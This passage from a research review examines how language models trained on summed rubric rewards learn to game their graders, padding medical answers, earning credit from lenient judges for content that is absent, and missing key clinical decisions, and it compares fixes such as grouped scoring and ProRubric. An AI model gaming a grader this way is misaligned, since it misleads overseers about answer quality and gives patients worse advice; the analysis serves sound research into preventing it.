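Clearer instructions may not help much. Mahmoud and colleagues had already told every judge to pass a criterion only if the answer meets all of its parts. The strong judge made about one-seventh as many errors as the weak one, but the mix of errors was almost the same. A safer design has the judge mark each criterion separately and multiplies the marks afterwards. The half-answer then earns credit only if the judge, asked about the latitude alone, mistakenly marks it as present.

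However, the 32.9 percent is a share of all errors, not the error rate on compound criteria. It would be large even for a careful judge if most RubricHub criteria were compound. The study doesn't report how many are, so we can't tell how many errors splitting them would have prevented.

### Better with the rubric, worse without it

The central result comes from the medical run with the strong judge, where undeserved credit is least common. The three frontier models compared the trained model's answers with those from the same model before rubric training, on 500 prompts. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when they didn't. Of the 432 prompts with a clear majority winner both with and without the rubric, the trained model won with it and lost without it on 304.

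The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall:

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved, and the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. In science, the trained model came closest to parity in the run with the strong judge, but it still won only 37.6 percent of the comparisons made without a rubric. On HealthBench prompts, which have physician-written rubrics, the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

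The judges weren't neutral about length, because their instructions asked them to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Human experts didn't compare the whole answers. A reader who prefers thoroughness might have rated the trained model's answers higher, but those answers still contained more false statements.

The extra errors seem to come more from the number of claims than from their quality. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the same prompts across checkpoints and found that the share of content criteria an answer met had a correlation of 0.44 with its total number of claims and 0.20 with its number of incorrect claims, but −0.01 with the share of its claims that were incorrect. If each claim is right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, a patient has a 40 percent chance of reading at least one false claim in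 an answer with 10 claims and a 79 percent chance in an answer with 30.

### Missing criteria, or criteria that are too cheap to fail

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the result to what the rubrics leave out. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead, ramble or overstate. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2 percent of the weight goes to criteria that reward the presence of something, and only 8.6 percent to criteria about correctness or about things the answer must not do. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of correctness and "must not do" criteria they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

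Their breakdown by type also shows where the reward came from. Multiplying each type's weight by the change in how often answers met it gives its contribution in percentage points:

| Type of criterion | Weight | Met before | Met after | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | +6.2 |
| List of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | +3.2 |
| Safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | +2.9 |
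| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | +0.8 |
| Style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | +0.6 |
| Correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | +0.1 |
| Prohibition | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −0.3 |

The policy gained 2.9 points from disclaimers such as advice to see a doctor, about nine times what it lost by breaking more prohibitions. So the rubrics did cover some of these failures, but the policy could offset them with points from other criteria. Adding up the scores allows this however complete the list of criteria is.

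Mahmoud and colleagues are careful to call their evidence correlational. They didn't change the rubrics and train again, and they name heavier weights and added negative criteria as the natural next experiments. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tried both in October, using the same base model, rubric collection and instructions for the rubric-free judge, though with a different training judge. They measured how often the trained model's medical answers beat the original model's:

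| Training reward | Win rate without a rubric | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Sum plus two criteria, for necessity and correctness | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Sum with heavier weights on absence criteria | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Harmonic mean of rubric score and precision | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Adding the two missing criteria to the sum hardly helped, probably because they are only a small part of a long rubric. They are also all-or-nothing, so an answer with one unnecessary sentence fails the criterion for necessity, and ten more don't lower its score any further.

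The method in the last row, FORK, measures the same two qualities sentence by sentence. Precision $P$ is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and the reward combines it with the rubric score $R$:

$$r = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An answer with a rubric score of 0.9 and a precision of 0.1 earns 0.18, where a plain average would give it 0.5.

The harmonic mean probably doesn't account for all of the improvement. When Ryu and colleagues averaged the two numbers instead, precision was slightly higher (55.3 against 53.2 percent), although the rubric score fell from 32.5 to 26.2 percent. An average is still a sum, so a sum can limit padding if it includes a measure of padding by degree and gives that measure half the weight. This supports the explanation that the rubric is missing criteria, though adding one more line to it isn't enough. It doesn't show how much harm comes from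 adding the marks. Measuring that requires an experiment like the one in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* that keeps the criteria fixed and changes only the aggregation.

Two answers from the policy that Ryu and colleagues trained on the plain sum have flaws that such scores can fail to reflect. Asked whether allergies cause coughing, the policy gives a reasonable answer, wishes the reader well and signs off as Qwen. Then it starts again under a new heading with much the same advice, and repeats this until the text breaks off. Asked for the work done by a force field around a circle, it correctly computes $2\pi$. It then claims, while checking the result, that the field is conservative, which would make the work zero, but still concludes that the answer is $2\pi$. This solution would pass all the criteria for the steps of the calculation and the final result, even though it contradicts itself.

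A designer can also look for omissions in a rubric before training starts. In *RubricArmor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this much as Tkachenko and colleagues do, using answers that meet every criterion but still fail the task. One such answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. They accept a revised rubric only if it gives the faulty answer a lower score. Across nine sets of answer pairs, this raised the share of pairs in which the better answer scored higher from 70.1 to 77.1 percent and barely increased the number of criteria.

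The search can find a contradiction or a wrong order of steps, since an answer can contain either and still get full marks. But it misses compensation, because an answer that fails an important criterion doesn't have full marks. The repair is also complete as soon as the score drops below 1, so the dangerous fuse instructions and the answer that puts Paris in Asia may each lose only one criterion's points.

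### Scoring a random part of the rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, August 2026) note that a policy can learn to exploit a rubric that never changes. Many criteria in RubricHub are generic, such as "well-organized", so a policy that learns to open with a tidy list can earn those points on every prompt. To counter this, they remove a random part of each rubric at every training step and compute the weighted sum from the rest. They keep at least three criteria and score all 16 answers to a prompt on the same ones, so that the answers can be compared fairly.

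They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy on HealthBench-Hard or on ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from Claude peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising to 72 percent.

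Dropping about half of the criteria left the peak almost unchanged, at 31.5 percent, but slowed the decline. It also raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2 to 30.1 percent in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 percent in science. Dropping 60 percent was slightly worse than dropping nothing.

Most of these figures come from single runs, and in one repeated experiment, only one of the two runs showed a gain. For the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, two runs with half of the criteria dropped averaged 26.2 and 23.1 percent, compared with 23.2 percent for the run without dropout. The main comparison uses the 26.2 figure. The gains in science are larger and appear at all three model sizes, so they are less likely to be due to chance.

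Could dropout restore a dependency between criteria? On average it can't. If each criterion stays in with probability $1-f$, the expected total for an answer is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j m_j w_j c_j\Big] = (1-f)\sum_j w_j c_j$$

where $m_j$ is 1 if criterion $j$ stays in and 0 if it drops out. This is the original sum multiplied by a constant. No product of marks appears in it, and products are what a joint requirement needs. Yang and colleagues derive the same result for the advantage before GRPO divides it by the group's standard deviation. They conclude that dropout acts through the noise it adds, which is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion, and they offer this as an intuition rather than an established mechanism.

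The division by the standard deviation does change the numbers a little. Take the four answers about the palace again, and suppose that each step scores only one of the two coordinates, chosen at random. (The real method would keep more criteria.) When only the longitude counts, the half-answer has an advantage of +1.00, and when only the latitude counts, −0.58. The average is still positive:

| Answer | Full sum | Dropout, on average | All-must-hold |
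|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | +1.51 | +1.37 | +1.73 |
| Only the longitude correct | +0.30 | +0.21 | −0.58 |
| Neither correct | −0.90 | −0.79 | −0.58 |

Dropout therefore weakens the incentive to give the useless half-answer but doesn't reverse it. It helps even less with order and consistency, because the full set of marks doesn't measure them, so no subset can.

A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or drops each group as a whole, so that a near-copy of a dropped criterion can't keep rewarding the same behaviour. One science prompt asks for the probability that a die shows neither a multiple of 5 nor an odd number. Its rubric has a group with one criterion for identifying the multiples of 5 and one for identifying the odd numbers. A solution needs both, so all-must-hold scoring could use this group and give credit only when both criteria are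 met. When Block Dropout keeps the group, though, it still gives credit for each criterion separately.

The pattern of gains also suggests that dropout mainly reduces how much the policy exploits the judge's errors. In the 8-billion-parameter science runs, the share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the stronger judge rejected fell from 37.3 to 29.5 percent. Without dropout, the policy's answers late in training were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfy a judge that grades structure leniently.

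### Revising the criteria during training

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) uses the term Vacuous Credit for credit given for content that isn't in the answer. In its example, a patient with a stent asks how often to go for checkups and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The policy only remarks that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

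To measure how often graders give credit for missing content, researchers took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 percent of the cases where it had credited the intact answer, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8 percent. When only generic statements were deleted, the two graders kept the credit in 93.1 and 95.0 percent of cases, respectively. The test assumes that GPT-5.5 deleted all the relevant content, but even if it failed to in a sizeable share of answers, the graders would still have awarded many points without the required content.

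MetaRubric, from October 2026, makes the judge give three scores between 0 and 1 for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest of the three counts. With $S$ for the weighted and normalised sum of these minimum scores, the rubric part of the reward is

$$R = \min(S, U)\cdot\frac{1+Q}{2}$$

Here $U$ rates how well evidence supports the answer's claims as a whole, and $Q$ is the lowest of three ratings for relevance, coherence and concision. A smaller part of the reward depends on whether another model can answer factual questions from the response alone.

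Between stages of training, the method gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy often fails and rewrites criteria that have proved ambiguous. A revision must bring the judge's verdicts closer to a set of reference verdicts, and it may clarify a requirement but not add one. For example, "considers the patient's location" can become "asks for the patient's location".

Fan and Yoon compared the method with ordinary GRPO and with three variants of that algorithm. The table gives accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of yes, no or maybe questions about medical abstracts, and the accuracy score on HealthBench-Hard:

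| Policy | Benchmark | GRPO | Best variant | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | PubMedQA | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | PubMedQA | 70.0 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-e2b | PubMedQA | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | HealthBench-Hard | 10.56 | 13.28 | 13.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | HealthBench-Hard | 7.15 | 9.72 | 10.34 |
| Gemma-e2b | HealthBench-Hard | 13.07 | 14.94 | 15.68 |

The gains over ordinary GRPO are large, but a different optimisation algorithm achieves most of them without this method. The 0.2-point lead for Qwen3-8B on PubMedQA is one question out of 500, and each configuration had a single run.

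Removing the evidence checks lowered Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench-Hard by 1.22 points. Freezing the wording and weights of the criteria lowered it by 3.17 points, to below the score from ordinary GRPO. The revisions don't seem to produce a generally better rubric, because a fresh policy trained on the final version scored only 9.04.

MetaRubric comes closer than dropout to judging the whole answer. The minimum restores the dependency between a claim and its support within each criterion, so an unsupported claim no longer earns its points. The cap $U$ prevents an answer from earning a high total despite unsupported claims elsewhere. The quality factor is milder, since an answer with a coherence rating of 0 can still keep half its reward. Fan and Yoon didn't test what this factor contributes.

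The score is still the sum of the marks for each criterion. An answer that gives only the palace's longitude is relevant, coherent, concise and well supported, so it keeps half credit. The revision step can't fix this, because making the longitude criterion depend on the latitude would add a requirement.

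## Clinical advice: extra points that make up for a missed decision

One message in HealthBench reads, in full, "My baby has a fever." A policy trained on a weighted sum of medical criteria answered it with 10,890 characters, or roughly 1,800 words, and failed both of the criteria physicians had written for the case. The first requires a referral that is urgent without being alarmist, and not so wordy that it distracts the parent from seeking care. The second requires the answer either to find out what determines whether the baby needs emergency care, such as its age, or to give advice for each likely situation.

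The case comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a September 2026 study that keeps the wording of every criterion the same and changes only how the marks are converted into a reward. It tests a different explanation from that of Mahmoud and colleagues, who had attributed a similar reversal to what rubrics leave out.

### Coverage rises and appropriateness falls

The study gives each medical policy two scores out of 100, one for rubric coverage and one for appropriateness. Rubric coverage is the HealthBench score under the criteria written for each prompt. Training optimises for the same kind of criteria, and most published work reports only this score. Appropriateness is the score under HealthBench's consensus criteria, which the policy never trains on. *RubricsTree* (2026) describes these as behaviours on which the physicians strongly agreed, such as when to refer someone to emergency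 care and how to respond under uncertainty. Roughly, coverage measures how much of the desirable content an answer contains, and appropriateness measures whether the answer makes the right decision for this user.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps with GRPO on the medical part of RubricHub. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report an average of more than 30 criteria per medical prompt. Their last step in writing a rubric is to look at two excellent answers and add criteria for whatever makes them exceptional. This helps tell strong models apart, but it also creates many points that have little to do with the main decision.

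Over three runs with different random seeds, average coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. For the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. A baseline that uses rubrics to guide exploration but still adds the marks had about the same appropriateness, at 26.7 for the 4B model. Judged by coverage alone, the training would have looked successful. Li and colleagues report that their trained 14-billion-parameter model beat GPT-5 on HealthBench, 69.3 to 67.2, but that score can't show whether appropriateness fell.

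The direction of the fall doesn't depend on the rubric. Two judges also compared answers blind and without criteria. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained 4B model in 65.7 percent of the pairs it could decide, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 93.6 percent.

The size of the fall is less certain. The main figures come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the drop was only 8.2 points when scored by a judge from the same family as the training judge. The share of the physicians' criteria that this second judge accepted and DeepSeek rejected rose from 27.5 percent before training to about 45 percent after. On a set of answers that physicians had also marked, DeepSeek's agreement with them was 0.62, close to the average physician's 0.65. It was furthest below the physicians on criteria for complex responses (0.45 against 0.57), which matters here because the study's answers were very long.

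### What each criterion pays

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the policy meets criterion $i$. Under a sum with positive weights, the expected reward and its slope are

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The slope is how much the reward increases for each unit of improvement on one criterion. It is constant, so it doesn't depend on how hard the criterion is or on what else the answer gets right.

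One training prompt comes from a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its rubric has 32 criteria worth a total of 233 points. An answer earns 10 points for listing urgent warning signs, 7 for describing whiplash or neck strain as a common injury, and 8 for stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the patient has already said. A policy trained to maximize points will start with the criteria it can already nearly meet, and those that only require repeating the prompt are among the easiest.

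All-must-hold scoring changes the rate. If group $k$ has combined weight $W_k$, and the policy meets the criteria independently of each other, then for a criterion $i$ in that group

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell}\prod_{j \in I_k,\; j \neq i} p_j$$

Increasing $p_i$, the chance of meeting the criterion, now raises the expected reward in proportion to the product of the chances of meeting the other criteria in its group. That product equals the chance of meeting the whole group divided by $p_i$, so within a group, the expected reward always rises fastest with improvement on the criterion the policy is least likely to meet.

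Here is an example with invented probabilities. A group has three equally weighted criteria, and the rates are shares of the group's weight.

| Criterion | Probability, early | Rate, sum | Rate, all-must-hold | Probability, later | Rate, sum | Rate, all-must-hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decision about urgent care | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| List of warning signs | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
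| Reminder to drink fluids | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

Between the two stages, the policy learns the easy criteria but nothing about the decision. Under the sum, its expected reward for the group rises from 0.40 to 0.67, and meeting the decision criterion still adds as much as it did at the start. With all-must-hold scoring, the expected reward rises from 0.05 to 0.16, but the decision criterion now adds more than three times as much as before. Raising the probability of meeting it from 0.2 to 0.5 would add 0.24 to the expected reward, compared with 0.10 under the sum.

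This argument concerns what the reward favours and doesn't prove what GRPO will learn. If the policy makes the right decision only once in 50 attempts, 85 percent of groups of eight answers won't contain it, and no aggregation rule can reward a decision that is absent from every answer. The study also tested whether policies more often completed groups of criteria that lacked just one at the start, as the formula suggests. They did, but this also happened under the plain sum.

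### Editing answers before any training

To measure each reward's incentives without training a policy, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases in ways that imitate what trained policies do, then recorded how many points out of 100 each reward gained or lost. "Grouped" means the criteria keep their original wording but earn credit only as a group.

| Edit | Sum | Grouped | Whole-list | ProRubric |
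|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Paraphrasing an answer shouldn't change its reward, but it does by about one point. When the criterion scores are summed, naming an item adds about seven times that much, while deleting the most important advice lowers the reward by less than the change from paraphrasing. If the two effects add, an answer that drops the decision and mentions one more item gains 6.4 points, so the extra item more than makes up for the missing decision.

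Grouping removes the points an answer gains for naming an item, as the formula predicts. But deleting the key recommendation doesn't lower the score any more than before (−0.8), probably because the untrained model's answers already fail most groups, and a failed group has no more points to lose. All-must-hold scoring penalizes a missing decision only when the answer meets the other criteria in its group.

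### The same criteria under other rules

The main experiment trains new policies with one change at a time. The table gives averages over three runs of the 4B model, except for the untrained model.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Grouped, same wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
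| Whole-list, same wording | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Grouping and whole-list scoring both keep the wording but stop adding single marks, and both raised appropriateness without losing coverage. Grouping recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost under the sum. Its runs ranged from 31.9 to 38.8, so even the worst beat the best run under the sum, 28.4. Whole-list scoring recovered 10.7 points and hardly varied between runs. With the 8B model it reached 47.6, slightly above ProRubric's 45.8.

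That is a strong showing for the simplest alternative, even if its single rating doesn't show which criteria an answer failed.

### Length and weights

Halving the maximum answer length, from 8,192 tokens to 4,096, made the answers 42 percent shorter but left appropriateness about the same. Length was an obvious possible cause because the trained policy writes almost four times as much as the untrained one. Every run that used the rubric judge's reward already penalized answers above 4,096 tokens.

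Those answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if answers returned to 3,000 characters. Whole-list scoring provides better evidence, because its answers are nearly as long as the sum's and score 10.7 points higher. ProRubric's answers also beat the sum's in 83 percent of the decided medical pairs in a blind comparison that limited both policies to 2,048 tokens.

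Some evaluations now charge for length directly. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) adjusts each HealthBench score $s$, on a scale from 0 to 1, by the answer's length $\ell$ in characters:

$$s_{\text{len}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000)$$

On the benchmark's Professional version, $c$ is $2.94 \times 10^{-5}$, or about 2.9 points per 1,000 characters. If we apply that rate to the coverage scores above, the sum's 5.5-point gain over the untrained model becomes a 20-point loss, which would have signaled a problem. But the policy with half the length limit would then beat the ordinary sum by almost 13 points, though its appropriateness is only 1.1 points higher. A length penalty detects padding but doesn't show whether the decision is right.

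Changing the weights didn't help either. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight, and turned criteria that asked for needless tests into penalties. If all criteria started with equal weights, these changes would have raised the critical criteria's share of the positive weight from 13.5 percent to about 38 percent, so answers could still have earned the other 62 percent from non-critical criteria. Appropriateness ended at 25.3.

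Even when wrong statements lose points, correct ones can make up for them. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ConRub-Med*, have the judge mark each medical criterion as correct (+1), missing (0) or wrong (−1), because a yes-or-no mark treats an omission and a false statement alike. This raised their model's HealthBench-Hard score from 32.7 to 36.4. But they note that an answer with two correct items and one wrong one has the same average as an answer with one correct item and two missing.

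### A penalty for moving away from the starting model

A KL penalty charges the policy for drifting away from a reference model, usually the one from which training began. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the objective as

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

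Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi_\theta$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy gives a word a probability of 0.5 where the reference model gives it 0.1, that word adds $\beta \ln 5$, or about $1.6\,\beta$, to the estimated penalty. The penalty is meant to limit how far the policy can exploit errors in the reward by keeping it near its starting point.

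| $\beta$ | Sum: appropriateness | Sum: coverage | ProRubric: appropriateness | ProRubric: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 | 32.1 | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 0.005 | 25.8 | 28.8 | 36.9 | 30.2 |
| 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 48.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 53.6 | 28.4 |

With the summed reward, small penalties removed most of the gain in coverage and restored almost no appropriateness. Only the largest penalty brought appropriateness near the untrained model's 54.1, and with that penalty, training barely changed the policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found something similar with learned reward models, where the penalty's effect on true quality was "akin to early stopping".

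Under the sum, training would have to stop very early to avoid the drop in appropriateness. In a repeat of the experiment that saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 by the first checkpoint. Under ProRubric, appropriateness was still 50.3 at that checkpoint, although it ended at 35.3.

ProRubric with $\beta = 0.01$ appears to offer the best trade-off in the table. It loses 6.1 points of appropriateness and gains 3.9 of coverage, while the unpenalised sum loses 28.1 and gains 5.5. But the researchers' preregistered test required ProRubric to lead by at least 10 points at $\beta = 0.005$ and at least 5 at $\beta = 0.04$. It met the first condition and narrowly failed the second, with a lead of 4.3.

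### Imitating good answers instead

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate given answers, with no reward. The researchers used about 26,000 answers published with RubricHub, each the best of six by rubric score. The 4B model's appropriateness rose to 66.3, well above the untrained model and higher than after training with any reward in the study. Its HealthBench score of 35.1 was about the same as ProRubric's 34.7.

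Elsewhere, it lowered the 4B model's score on MedQA, a test of medical exam questions, by 5.7 points and the 8B model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions by 12 points. Both reinforcement learning methods gained about seven points on the science questions.

The researchers conclude that the data are harmful only when used as an additive reward. That seems right, though this comparison is less controlled than the others. Li and colleagues collected the answers from several models, and if those models were better than Qwen3-4B, imitating them would raise appropriateness regardless of the rubrics. The same weighted sum also picked the answers, but choosing the best of six leaves far less room to exploit a score than hundreds of optimisation steps do.

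### ProRubric and its failure clauses

ProRubric, the study's own method, rewrites each rubric once before training. A language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical protocol and writes a paragraph for each group. Each paragraph explains what a good answer achieves at that stage and ends with a failure clause, a condition that voids the whole group whatever else the answer contains.

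For the patient in the car accident, the 32 criteria became four groups:

| Group | Weight | Some of the conditions that void it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an emergency | 59 | Presents the situation as not urgent, or doesn't tell the patient not to eat or drink |
| Possible causes | 118 | Gives only harmless explanations, or states a definite diagnosis |
| Expected examinations | 36 | Omits CT scans of both regions |
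| Clear communication | 20 | Uses unexplained jargon, or ends without the key safety message |

Unlike a penalty, a failure clause takes away points that the answer can't earn back within the group. It can also cover things no criterion mentions. None of the original medical criteria forbade needless tests, so adding one didn't lower the summed score, but it lowered the ProRubric score by 5.8 points. The clauses can be harsh, though. An answer that tells the accident patient to go straight to hospital but doesn't mention food and drink gets no credit for recognising an emergency.

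In medicine, the failure clauses and the rewriting have little measurable benefit. Grouping the criteria with their original wording scores 34.9, and ProRubric without its failure clauses scores 34.5. The full method scores 36.8, but that gain of about two points is smaller than the spread of its three runs, which range from 34.5 to 39.8. The ablation may understate the clauses' effect because it removed only sentences that matched certain phrases.

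A version in which the judge gives each group 0 to 3 points, for partial success, scored 36.3, so strict yes-or-no credit doesn't seem to be what matters either. Medical schools face a version of this trade-off. *Use of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* describes a 62-item test for health workers in Nigeria, in which trainees must perform every critical step correctly and 80 percent of the others. *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* notes that educators often insist on a pass in every part, although exams that let one part make up for another tend to be more reliable. A rubric shows why, since a judge that marks each criterion correctly 95 percent of the time gets a whole group of eight right only about two times in three.

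Merging all the criteria into a single group shows another drawback of strict credit. Appropriateness was 36.9, as good as ProRubric's, but coverage dropped to 33.5. In about two thirds of the groups of eight answers, all eight received the same reward, which gave GRPO no training signal. Zhu and colleagues handle such ties by having a second judge compare the tied answers in pairs, in both orders, and using only the preferences that are the same in both. In their own training, this raised the HealthBench-Hard score from 36.4 to 39.0.

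### Where the repair stops

ProRubric's score of 36.8 is still 17 points below the untrained model's. The researchers call this a trade-off, since the untrained model's cautious answers miss most of the requirements. In blind comparisons, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's medical answers in about two thirds of the decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80 percent.

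One reason for the gap is that ProRubric still adds up the points from its groups. An answer that fails to recognise the emergency after the car accident but passes the other three groups earns 174 of 233 points, or 0.75. Answers with more material can still earn more points, and ProRubric's answers run to 9,800 characters.

*HealthCraft* (2026), a training environment for emergency medicine, gives an answer zero reward if it fails any safety-critical criterion, much as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* does. Models routinely meet 10 of 11 criteria on a task there and earn nothing. Other points therefore can't make up for failing a criterion that someone has marked as safety-critical, but the rule worsens the shortage of useful comparisons when a policy is weak. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) uses a milder rule for evaluation. It records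 a safety failure as a separate flag that good ratings elsewhere can't cancel, and keeps the other ratings for analysing errors.

The results also depend on the subject. To compare domains, the study scored 200 prompts in each on four general criteria: whether an answer deals with the main request first, suits the user's situation, avoids useless or repeated material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. These are the average changes from the untrained model:

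| Domain | Sum | ProRubric | Sum's reward for naming an item | Sum's reward for adding unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Scientific rubrics are shorter, with 7.5 criteria on average, and require steps such as deriving a threshold energy. Mentioning a term doesn't satisfy such a criterion, but correct material that nobody requested still earns points. In science, changing only the aggregation and keeping the wording helped little. Grouping, whole-list scoring and rewriting the criteria one by one each recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5 points. The study didn't test ProRubric without failure clauses in science, so we can't tell whether the clauses or the combination of grouping and rewriting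 made the difference.

It is also debatable whether the scientific answers got worse overall. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the sum policy's answers better in 262 of 300 blind pairs, even though it failed nearly all of those answers for redundancy. On ResearchQA, where breadth is part of the task, the sum scored 62.9 and ProRubric scored 61.1.

Writing improved under the plain sum, and the study doesn't firmly explain why. The researchers tested whether the reason was that writers work new material into a text instead of adding it at the end. Placement made little difference when they inserted similar amounts of material both ways.

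### How much missing criteria explain

Changing the aggregation alone changed appropriateness scores, so missing criteria can't explain the whole loss in medicine, though it is harder to say how much they do explain. ProRubric's gain of 10.8 points doesn't isolate the effect of aggregation, because failure clauses add content to the rubric. Whole-list scoring may also add content. It took 4.5 points off answers with a needless test that no criterion forbids, so the judge was apparently applying its own standards. Grouping with the original wording gives the cleanest estimate of aggregation's effect, 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, or about a third.

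Another experiment in the study supports Mahmoud and colleagues more than the study's main argument would suggest. The researchers added a criterion to every rubric requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Under the plain sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did. It also raised appropriateness to 43.1 under ProRubric and 44.1 under whole-list scoring, so adding the criterion and changing the scoring method seem to fix partly different problems.

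Ryu and colleagues gained almost nothing by adding two general criteria to a summed score. Their result may differ from this study's because they measured success differently, but the weights may also explain the difference. In this study, the new criterion weighs as much as an average ProRubric group, or between a sixth and a third of the total.

The researchers leave this criterion out of ProRubric because it requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so training on it would partly prepare a policy for the test. The criterion also responds mainly to length. The training judge failed 54 percent of the untrained model's answers on it. That rose to 82 percent when the researchers stuffed the answers with terms from the rubric, but only to 57 percent when they deleted the sentence with the key advice.

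## Credit that should depend on another criterion

In the groups in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, failing any criterion voids all the others. With prerequisites and conditional criteria, one criterion depends on another but not the reverse. Lv and colleagues studied these one-way relations in June 2026. They use the term "false credit propagation" for cases where a criterion raises or lowers the reward even though the condition that would justify it is absent.

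### Correct marks and a wrong total

Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for correctly reporting a drug trial's result and 5 points for using that result well to compare treatments. The trial found that the drug raises the risk of stroke. One answer claims that the drug lowers the risk, then reasons carefully from there, weighing the supposed benefit against cost and limiting it to patients like those in the trial. A judge that looks at one criterion at a time should fail this answer on the first criterion and can reasonably pass it on the second. Neither mark is wrong, but the answer recommends a harmful drug and still earns 5 of 10 points, as much as an answer that reports the trial correctly and reasons poorly.

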